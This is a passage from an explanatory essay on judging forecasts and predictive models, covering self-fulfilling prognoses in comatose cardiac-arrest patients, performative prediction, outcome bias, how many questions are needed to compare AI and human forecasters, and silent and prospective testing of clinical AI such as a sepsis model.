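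The guideline may make more mistakes than this, because many patients didn't have all the tests. Only 18 of the 108 patients with good outcomes had the nerve test, for example, so it couldn't have wrongly flagged the other 90. Doctors who expect a patient to die may also treat that patient less intensively, even if they don't withdraw life support.

In an Italian study by Scarpino, Lolli and colleagues (2019), *Neurophysiological and neuroradiological test for early poor outcome*, doctors didn't withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, except after brain death. The tests didn't wrongly predict a poor outcome for any of the 88 patients with good outcomes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Scarpino and colleagues had chosen the cut-off for each test to produce no false alarms in these same patients. Finding out whether the cut-offs work requires testing them on new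 patients.

#### Excluding patients whose care was withdrawn

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied 101 comatose patients in German hospitals, leaving out anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. Among patients with a good outcome after a year, first-week tests had wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in five of 29 because of missing eye reflexes and in two of 19 because of their EEG. One patient had two bad signs in the first week, but both were gone by the second week and the patient recovered. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs by day 14 had a good outcome, though with so few patients the true recovery rate could be as high as about 20%.

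Leaving out patients whose care was withdrawn could make the signs seem more or less predictive than they are. Goetze and colleagues therefore compared 39 of these patients with the rest. The 39 had signs at least as bad as those of patients who had done poorly despite continued care, which suggests that doctors hadn't withdrawn care from people who looked likely to recover.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the doctors knew the test results. If they withdrew care from patients with bad signs, the withdrawal group would have bad signs even if some of its patients could have recovered. The two groups also had few comparable patients. Among those with a nerve test, 48% of the withdrawal group had no brain response, compared with three of 61 (about 5%) in the main group. Goetze and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a self-fulfilling prophecy.

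Together, these studies make it unlikely that the guideline's good record is mainly self-fulfilling, but they don't justify withdrawing treatment on weaker grounds. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

#### Asking experts what would have happened

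In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at an American centre and estimate the chance that each patient would have woken up and left hospital if life support had continued. Three or four experts discussed each case and then answered independently. In 63.8% of cases at least one of them put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did.

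The 63.8% is easy to misread because a case counted if even one expert saw a 1% chance, and the typical estimate was below 1%. In only 18 cases did every expert put the chance at 10% or more. The summary describes all 1,431 patients as having died after withdrawal, but 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. A panel like this can identify doubtful withdrawals, but its estimates are opinions about outcomes nobody observed.

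The definition of a good outcome also differs between the studies. Elmer and colleagues included patients who woke up but depended on others for daily care. Youn and colleagues counted such patients as poor outcomes, so some of their correct predictions of a poor outcome were about people who had regained consciousness.

#### Training AI on these records

An AI system trained on hospital records can learn doctors' past decisions as if they were facts about the disease. *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (2023) treats withdrawal of life support as a competing event, separate from other deaths. This stops the model from confusing the two, but doesn't show which patients would have woken up if life support had continued.

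*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But the patients whose outcomes then count most may be unusual. If doctors continue treatment despite bad signs mainly when the patient is young, a model that learns from those cases may be too optimistic about older patients.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general mathematical account of how predictions can change outcomes in *Performative Prediction*. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. This distribution changes with $\theta$, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is the same for every $\theta$.

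Let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the model's error on a case $Z$. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

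To find the optimal model, we score each candidate on the data that results from using it. To check whether the current model is stable, we keep the data that resulted from using it and check whether another model would fit that data better. If none would, retraining on that data returns the same model.

#### An example with one parameter

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as an example, but their formula also works for loans. A bank has two groups of applicants of equal size, a riskier one ($x=1$) and a safer one ($x=-1$). It predicts a default probability of $\tfrac12+\theta x$. It charges more interest when the prediction is higher, which makes default more likely, so the true probability is

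$$\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x.$$

$\mu$ is the real difference between the groups, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's effect. Suppose both are 0.2. If the bank starts with $\theta=0.2$, it predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default, and 74% do. It retrains and predicts 74%, and then 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%, where $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$. The model is then stable and its predictions are perfectly calibrated.

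The optimal model has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=\tfrac13$. It predicts an 83% chance of default for the riskier group, of whom only 77% default. Yet its average squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.1875. This is because the bank's exaggerated predictions make the riskier group more likely to default and the other group less likely, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are further from 50%.

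If predictions are self-defeating, $\varepsilon$ is negative and retraining overshoots. With $\varepsilon=-0.5$, the bank's $\theta$ goes from 0.2 to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.125, and eventually settles near 0.133.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the error function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any effect on the data, for a broad class of methods that learn as the data arrive. But each round of retraining requires using a new model and waiting for its outcomes, so three rounds would take thirty years for a model that predicts ten-year heart attack risk. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also notes that introducing a model often costs far more than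 collecting data.

A model can be stable and optimal without doing any good. The model that predicted death for all 100 comatose patients is both, since its predictions always come true and its error is zero.

### How a harmful model keeps a good score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) asks whether hospitals would notice such harm by monitoring a model's discrimination (its c statistic). In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose their radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

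Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Survive six months, before the model | Survive six months, after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50 | 30 |
| c statistic | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The c statistic improves even though twenty more patients die, because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and they now do much worse.

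A beneficial model can appear to fail in the same way. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a heart attack for 100 patients and a 20% risk for another 100. If doctors treat only the first group and halve its risk, both groups have 20 heart attacks, and the model's c statistic falls from 0.62 to 0.50, no better than guessing. A hospital that relied on the c statistic would abandon a model that had helped doctors prevent 20 heart attacks.

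Calibration does reveal a change in both examples. The cancer model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 30% survived. But if the hospital then retrains the model to predict 30%, its predictions will be accurate again and the same patients will still go without radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes.

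Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. In that setting, the direction of the change in the c statistic does show whether the model helped or harmed patients, provided we know what doctors did before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In a real hospital, other things change at the same time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. Comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients measures whether the model is useful, which matters more to patients than whether its predictions were accurate.

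### Finding out what would have happened

#### Silent running

The simplest way to stop a prediction from changing the outcome is to hide it. Silent running, which is also a stage in testing clinical AI, hides a system's predictions from everyone responsible for the patients. The heart attack model would then predict 40% and be scored against 40 heart attacks.

Hiding a model's predictions from doctors works only if they aren't already acting on the same information. If a silent model predicts a poor outcome from an EEG, and doctors read the same EEG and withdraw care, the prediction will still look right. Goetze and colleagues couldn't hide the test results because the tests were part of routine care. Hiding a correct warning may also cause a patient to miss a treatment that would have helped. That risk is easier to justify before there is strong evidence that the model works.

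#### Random withholding

Once a model is in use, a hospital can keep checking it by hiding a random share of its predictions. Because the selection is random, the patients whose predictions are hidden are similar to the others.

If the hospital hides 100 of the heart attack model's 40% warnings, and doctors wouldn't otherwise treat those patients, about 20 people will have heart attacks that the drug would have prevented. A more effective drug would make that number higher. The hospital could then estimate the true risk with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Hiding only 25 warnings would lead to about five preventable heart attacks, but the standard error would be about 10 points, too large to detect a modest error in the model.

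Doctors may also learn from the warnings they do see and start to recognise similar patients without help. The outcomes of the hidden cases would then no longer show what happens without the model. Withholding predictions from whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem, but requires more patients because outcomes within a ward tend to be similar.

For comatose patients, restricting when doctors can withdraw care comes closer to guaranteeing that treatment continues than hiding the prognosis does. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* describes a trial in which doctors must wait for a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after a patient joins, before they can withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. This rule prevents the earliest self-fulfilling predictions but not later ones, and it keeps some patients with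 no chance of recovery on life support for longer.

#### Predictions under a stated treatment policy

A prediction is easier to check if it specifies the treatment. "Your risk of a heart attack is 40%" is ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether you take a preventive drug. "Your risk is 40% without the drug and 20% with it" contains two predictions, and a heart attack in someone who took the drug counts only against the 20% figure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the risk under each treatment option when the aim is to choose a treatment.

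Each patient lives through only one of the two futures, so researchers have to estimate the other from different patients. Suppose 50 frail patients have a 60% risk of a heart attack without the drug, and 50 robust patients have a 20% risk. Doctors treat only the frail patients, whose risk falls to 30%. The records then show 15 heart attacks among the treated patients and 10 among the rest, so the drug looks harmful.

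Researchers can correct for this if doctors recorded who was frail, and if they left some frail patients untreated or treated some robust ones. Researchers also have to assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which, as with dropout, the records alone can't confirm. No statistical method can help if every patient of a certain type received the same treatment. For example, if a hospital withdraws life support from everyone with two bad signs, its records can't show how such patients would do with continued care. Randomly assigning the treatment would solve both problems, but withdrawing life support at random would be unethical.

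#### Decision markets

When an organisation uses forecasts to choose between options, it can later check only the forecast for the option it chose. A decision market runs a prediction market for each option and uses the prices to decide. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organisation always picks the option with the best forecast, traders may have a reason to lie.

Suppose a city is choosing between flood defences A and B, and a market gives A an 80% chance of working and B a 20% chance. A trader knows that the true chances are 80% for A and 60% for B. The market rewards her for improving the Brier score of the option the city builds, and cancels all bets on the other. If she honestly raises B to 60%, the city builds A and she earns nothing. If she also lowers A to 50%, the city builds B and she can expect to earn $(0.2-0.6)^2=0.16$. She loses nothing by lying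 about A, because nobody finds out how A would have done. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result of this kind by Othman and Sandholm, in which a fully informed trader can gain by making the organisation choose a worse option.

The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the city builds the favourite with 95% probability and the other option with 5%. If the trader is honest, she has a 5% chance of a payment 20 times as large for B, so she still expects 0.16. If she lies about A, she expects to lose $(0.5-0.8)^2=0.09$ on it, leaving her with 0.07, so honesty pays better. The weights for censored patients work the same way, with rare observations counting for more.

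To get honest forecasts, the city has to build the worse defence 5% of the time. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the organisation can make this probability as small as it likes, but payments then become very erratic and its largest possible loss grows. With a probability of 0.1%, it would have to multiply payments by 1,000. The city must also build whichever defence the draw selects. If traders expect it to overrule an unlucky draw, they can lie about the unpopular option without risk.

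Random choice is easier to accept when a bad draw does little harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies it to forecasts of whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, with payments scaled up to compensate. Traders then have a reason to forecast every result carefully, and at worst researchers repeat an uninteresting study.

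### Forecasts of public events

Public forecasts can change events too. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures, which slow the spread. *Carroll Mechanisms* mentions voters who respond to predictions about an election. Such a prediction can be self-defeating if the favourite's supporters stay at home because they think the election is won, or self-fulfilling if donors abandon the underdog.

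One solution is to ask forecasters what will happen if the government does nothing, but their forecasts can't be checked if it acts. The forecasts can also mislead people about whether restrictions work, because governments tend to impose them when an outbreak looks bad. Forecasters may therefore correctly expect more deaths with restrictions than without them, even though the restrictions save lives.

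Influence over the event also undermines proper scoring rules. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't change the probability of the event. Suppose depositors read a famous forecaster's estimate, $p$, of the chance that a bank will fail, and their reaction makes the true chance $0.3+0.6p$. The only estimate that matches the chance it produces is 75%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. If she says 100% instead, the bank fails with a probability of 90% and her expected score improves to 0.10, since lower scores are better. If the true chance were $0.1+0.6p$, she would do best to say 0%, which would calm depositors. In both cases the score rewards her for making the event more predictable, regardless of whether that helps or harms the bank.

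Some people can influence an event directly, not just by forecasting it. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if an event happens cost 5 cents each. Someone who buys 10,000 of them for $500 makes a profit if they can bring the event about for less than $9,500. The risk of manipulation is greatest when one person controls the outcome and many people are betting on it, as in the market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit. Anyone who could choose his clothes could have settled the question, apart from the dispute over what counted as a suit.

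A market can limit the size of bets or ban people who could affect the result. Limits reduce the profit from tampering, but also the reward for honest research. Bans are hard to enforce, and they exclude people who often know the most about the event. An evaluator who wants to measure foresight is safer leaving out any question whose answer the forecaster could have influenced, since a correct forecast may only show that the forecaster could make it come true.

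## Luck, outcome bias and the number of outcomes needed

A forecaster gives a bill a 90% chance of passing, and parliament rejects it. Her Brier penalty is 0.81, but this doesn't show that her forecast was wrong, because one in ten events with a 90% chance should not happen. Suppose a critic thinks the true chance was 80%. Rejection is twice as likely under the critic's estimate as under hers (20% against 10%), so it is weak evidence against her forecast. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

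People often treat a single outcome as decisive. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging the quality of a decision by its result, even though the result adds no information about what the decision-maker could have known.

### The experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

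The doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the average gap between the two ratings was 0.70 points. In 44% of pairs, students gave the higher rating to the decision that turned out well. In 9% they gave it to the one that turned out badly, and in 46% they rated both the same.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

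Some students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description mentioned. A later experiment therefore used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he turned the gamble down, they rated his choice of the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

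Another possible objection is that "a bad decision" can mean one that ended badly. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the decision ratings from students who said the outcome shouldn't count. The bias was smaller but didn't disappear.

| Experiment | What students judged | Average gap | Share of the scale | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medical decisions | 0.70 | 12% | 0.90 |
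| 2 | Medical decisions, three sets | 3.5 to 5.0 | 6–8% | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| 3 | Gambles taken | 9.9 | 17% | 0.85 |
| 3 | Gambles turned down | 5.0 | 8% | 0.66 |
| 4 | Medical decisions, stricter test | 2.9 | 5% | 0.39 |

The last column shows the average gap divided by its standard deviation across students, calculated from the published t-values. The bias shifted ratings by a modest fraction of the scale, but it appeared in every experiment in the table.

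Baron and Hershey suggested that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side. When a patient dies, for example, the 8% risk seems more important. They found some support for this in the second experiment, where students gave more weight to the arguments for surgery after a success. But this happened only when a doctor, rather than the patient, had made the decision, so shifting attention can't be the whole explanation.

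The samples were small, and each student saw both versions of every case. Some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would hide part of the bias, while others may have guessed what the experiment was about. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online. They compared people who had read about different outcomes, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. They again found a bias in the same direction. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication on record and marks it as successful.

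### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that the outcome is legitimate evidence about a decision when the person judging it lacks some of that information, as a patient's family or a hospital manager usually does.

Suppose surgeons at a hospital make 20% of their decisions to operate carelessly, without checking whether the patient's heart is strong enough. After a careless decision, 24% of patients die, compared with 8% after a careful one. A manager learns that a patient has died but hasn't seen the file. Bayes' rule tells her how far to revise her opinion:

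$$\frac{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{death})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{death})}=\frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})}\times\frac{P(\text{death}\mid\text{careless})}{P(\text{death}\mid\text{careful})}.$$

The right-hand side is $(0.2/0.8)\times(0.24/0.08)=0.75$, so the probability that the decision was careless is 43%. If the patient had survived, the probability would have fallen from 20% to 17%. The manager is right to be more suspicious after the death, though the decision was still more likely careful than careless.

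If she then reads the file and sees that the surgeon did check the patient's heart, the probability of this kind of carelessness falls to zero, and the death can't raise it again. Baron and Hershey's students were in that position. The more an evaluator knows about how someone made a decision, the less the result should change her rating.

The same arithmetic shows why investigating only the deaths is a mistake. Of 1,000 operations, 200 follow careless decisions, and 48 of those operations end in death. Another 64 patients die after careful decisions. An inquiry into all 112 deaths would find 48 careless decisions but miss the 152 whose patients survived. Reviewing a random sample of all operations would give the hospital a better idea of how often its surgeons are careless.

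Investigators who know about a death may also overestimate how predictable it was. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 work on this hindsight bias, which Baron and Hershey cite, people who knew how a story ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't, even when they were trying to guess what the others would say. A hospital can reduce both biases by having reviewers rate each decision from the file before they learn the result. Reviewers can then revise the rating, but only to account for information missing from the file.

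### How averaging separates skill from luck

Outcomes are much more informative when there are many similar judgments. If the forecaster from the start of this section gives a 90% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and her probabilities are right, about ten should fail to happen, with a standard deviation of three. If the true chance is 80% each time, about 20 should fail to happen, with a standard deviation of four. Twenty failures are about 85 times as likely at a true chance of 80% as at 90%, while ten failures are about 39 times as likely at 90% as at 80%.

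Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so it partly cancels out in the average, while a real difference in skill remains. But luck's effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is truly better by 0.01 on the Brier score. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. Over $n$ independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt n$.

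By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference will sometimes fall short of the true one, so researchers want a margin. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. This gives

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times0.15}{0.01}\right)^2=42^2=1{,}764.$$

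A true difference of 0.02 would need only 441 questions, and one of 0.005 would need 7,056.

Having both forecasters answer the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because a surprising event worsens both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. If the two answered separate sets of equally hard questions, and each forecaster's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, each would have to answer 9,800 questions to give the comparison the same power.

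#### Related questions

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but ten questions about one election aren't. A forecaster who overestimates a party's support will probably do badly on most of them. If questions come in clusters of $m$, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For clusters of ten questions with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, so the comparison needs about 6,500 questions instead of 1,764. Each cluster of ten provides as much information as 2.7 independent questions, and a cluster of 1,000 would provide only as much as 3.3. An organiser therefore learns more by adding new topics than by adding questions about the same election.

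Even a large test leaves some uncertainty. The best system from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, scored 0.116 on 2,386 resolved questions, with an interval from 0.109 to 0.123. If the company treated the questions as independent when calculating the interval, but they were clustered as above, the interval should be about 1.9 times as wide.

### Bots against professional forecasters

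Metaculus has compared a team of AI bots with a team of professional forecasters in six seasons since 2024. In spring 2026 both teams had ten members and answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts but not the bots'. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score is a version of the logarithmic rule. If an event happens, the professionals' lead on that question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the bots'. The table shows their average lead per question. Wilson gave a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the approximate interval in the last row.

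| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6.0 to 6.5 |

A lead of 0.26 is tiny, like saying 70.2% instead of 70.0% for events that happen. A p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The interval also includes a real advantage for either team as large as saying about 75% instead of 70% for events that happen, which many users would care about.

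A gap that isn't statistically significant can be misleading. At the end of 2024, the professionals' lead of 8.9 points over the bots wasn't significant, and a reader could have concluded that the bots had caught up. The professionals won by a clear margin in each of the next two seasons.

To show that the teams are practically equal, Metaculus would first have to choose the largest lead it considers negligible. The whole interval would then have to fall within that limit in either direction. If the limit were two points, neither 2026 season would meet this standard.

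Detecting a lead as small as those in 2026 would take far more questions. In spring, the lead had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions, so detecting a true lead of 1.25 points with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions, nearly 17 times as many as Metaculus used. Detecting a true lead of 0.26 points would take about 38,000. Bot makers would have replaced their systems many times before Metaculus had asked that many questions.

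The series does show that the lead narrowed between spring 2025 and spring 2026, by 18.8 points, or about four times the standard error of the change. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result. Better bots are the most natural explanation for the narrowing, but easier questions could also have contributed, because neither team can gain much of a lead when both can confidently predict most events. The further fall from spring to summer is not evidence of progress, because luck alone could easily produce a change that small (p = 0.784).

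In the spring results, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. If the questions were independent and each team had an even chance on every one, such a split would occur less than 1% of the time. But when the bots won, they often won by more, which brought the average close to zero. The average score therefore gives little reason to prefer either team, although a user who wants the better forecast most of the time would have preferred the professionals.

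### Why the winner is partly lucky

Metaculus chose its spring bot team by ranking the bots on 227 questions and taking the top ten. It then compared the team with the professionals on the remaining questions. Choosing the team on the comparison questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on them and made the team look better than it was.

The same problem affects the winner of any large contest. Suppose entrants' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, luck adds a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of how far an entrant's skill is above average is then her lead over the average score multiplied by

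$$\frac{4^2}{4^2+3^2}=0.64.$$

If the winner finishes 15 points above average, we should expect her to finish 9.6 points above average in the next contest against similar entrants. She is probably very good, but about a third of her lead was luck. With four times as many independent questions, the standard deviation of luck would fall to 1.5 points and the multiplier would rise to 0.88. The Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck probably contributes a good deal to its winners' scores.

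The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If all the prices were fair and he added no money, his chance of doing this without skill was at most 35 divided by 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, however he placed his bets. For one trader named in advance, that would be strong evidence of skill. But this trader stood out because he had won, with the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If a million unskilled traders had each bet in the way most likely to produce such a gain, about 18 would have succeeded. Most traders don't bet that way, which makes skill a more likely explanation, but his later bets would be a better test.

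Luck can also affect several entrants together. In summer, four of the ten professionals outscored all 274 bots, which seems like strong evidence for the professionals because so many bots had a chance to get lucky. The evidence is weaker if the professionals could again read each other's forecasts, as in spring, because one good idea could then have raised all four scores.

### Rare and severe events

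Averaging works only if there are enough outcomes to average, and for rare disasters there usually aren't. Suppose two engineers estimate the chance that a dam will fail in a given year. The first says 0.1% and the second, correctly, says 1%. The dam has a 60% chance of surviving the next 50 years. If it does, the first engineer will have the better score every year, and the town below may decide to spend less on repairs.

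By the same calculation, it would take about 3,800 years of observations, during which we would expect 38 dams to fail, to have an 80% chance of showing that the second engineer is better. Records from 400 similar dams would provide enough data in under ten years, but only if the dams fail independently. A flood or an earthquake can damage many at once, so thousands of dam-years may contain only a few independent tests. We can't enlarge the sample this way for a global pandemic, because we have only one world to observe.

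An average score also gives little weight to the events that matter most. If a forecaster answers 1,000 questions and misses the one catastrophe among them, her average Brier score rises by at most 0.001. An evaluator could weight each question by the damage at stake, but then her score would depend almost entirely on that one catastrophe, and so mostly on luck again.

A government deciding whether to trust an AI system's estimate of pandemic risk can look at the system's record of forecasting elections and oil prices. That record is useful evidence of general forecasting skill, but the system may be worse at estimating risks with few precedents. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers still need to find out how far AI forecasters' success on traditional questions carries over to other kinds.

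## Prospective tests of clinical AI against retrospective accuracy

Hospitals hold millions of records of patients whose outcomes are already known, so a company can run a retrospective test of a diagnostic AI system on thousands of cases in an afternoon. In a prospective test, the system judges new patients before anyone knows their outcomes. In 2019, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* noted that the vast majority of studies of medical AI had been retrospective, and warned that accuracy would probably be lower on new patients.

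### Why accuracy is often higher on stored records

Researchers often choose stored records with a clear diagnosis and a good image. Say a system detects 95% of obvious tumours and 60% of faint ones. If nine in ten tumours in the stored collection are obvious, it detects 91.5% of all the tumours there. In a clinic where only half are obvious, it detects 77.5%.

Records also contain information entered after a doctor suspected the disease. Doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model that uses the order as an input can "predict" sepsis very accurately, but its warning would come too late to help on the ward.

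Patients and equipment change too. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start seeing younger patients, and a model can depend on features of the old data that nobody thought mattered.

Developers can also tune a system to the test data without meaning to. If they try 20 versions on the same 100 patients with the disease and publish the best result, they are partly selecting for luck. Even if every version truly detects 80% of cases, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average, provided the versions make unrelated mistakes.

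Lastly, a system can be accurate and still fail in a working clinic. Google encountered this problem in Thailand, where image quality and internet connections affected how clinics used its system for screening photographs of the retina. A hypothetical system might detect 90% of disease in the photographs it can grade, but be unable to grade a fifth of all photographs. If disease is equally common in the ungraded photographs and nobody follows up those patients, the clinic detects only 72% of the disease. A retrospective study that left out the ungradable photographs would still report 90%.

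Some of these causes can instead make prospective accuracy higher than retrospective accuracy. If the stored records come from a specialist hospital that sees the hardest cases, a system may do better on ordinary patients.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective external validation | The system judges old records from a hospital that didn't supply its training data | Whether accuracy carries over to other patients | Whether the system works on live data |
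| Silent running | The system judges new patients, but their doctors don't see the results | Accuracy on live data | How doctors would respond |
| Live use | Doctors see the results and can act on them | Whether people use the system, and what goes wrong | How patients would have done without it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or doctors get the system | Its effect on care and outcomes | Whether the effect holds elsewhere or for later versions |

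Accuracy is hardest to interpret in live use, because an alert can change the outcome it is scored against.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that Kwong, Erdman and colleagues built to predict, from ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys, which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's c statistic was 0.90. They then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new clinic visits, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed and its c statistic was 0.50, no better than guessing.

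The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so Kwong and colleagues first adjusted for age and side, but this hardly helped. The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the c statistic to about 0.85.

The 0.85 did not come from independent data, because Kwong and colleagues had used the same 523 kidneys to find the fault. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, in which the model scored 0.91 to 0.92. It still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that had no obstruction.

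*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that hospitals don't yet have a standard way of running silent trials. A claim that a system passed one therefore means little without details of how long the trial ran, on whom, and who was kept from seeing its results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic had built and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported c statistics of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

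*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a c statistic of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so it missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Acting on every alert could therefore have brought earlier antibiotics to at most 7% of patients with sepsis.

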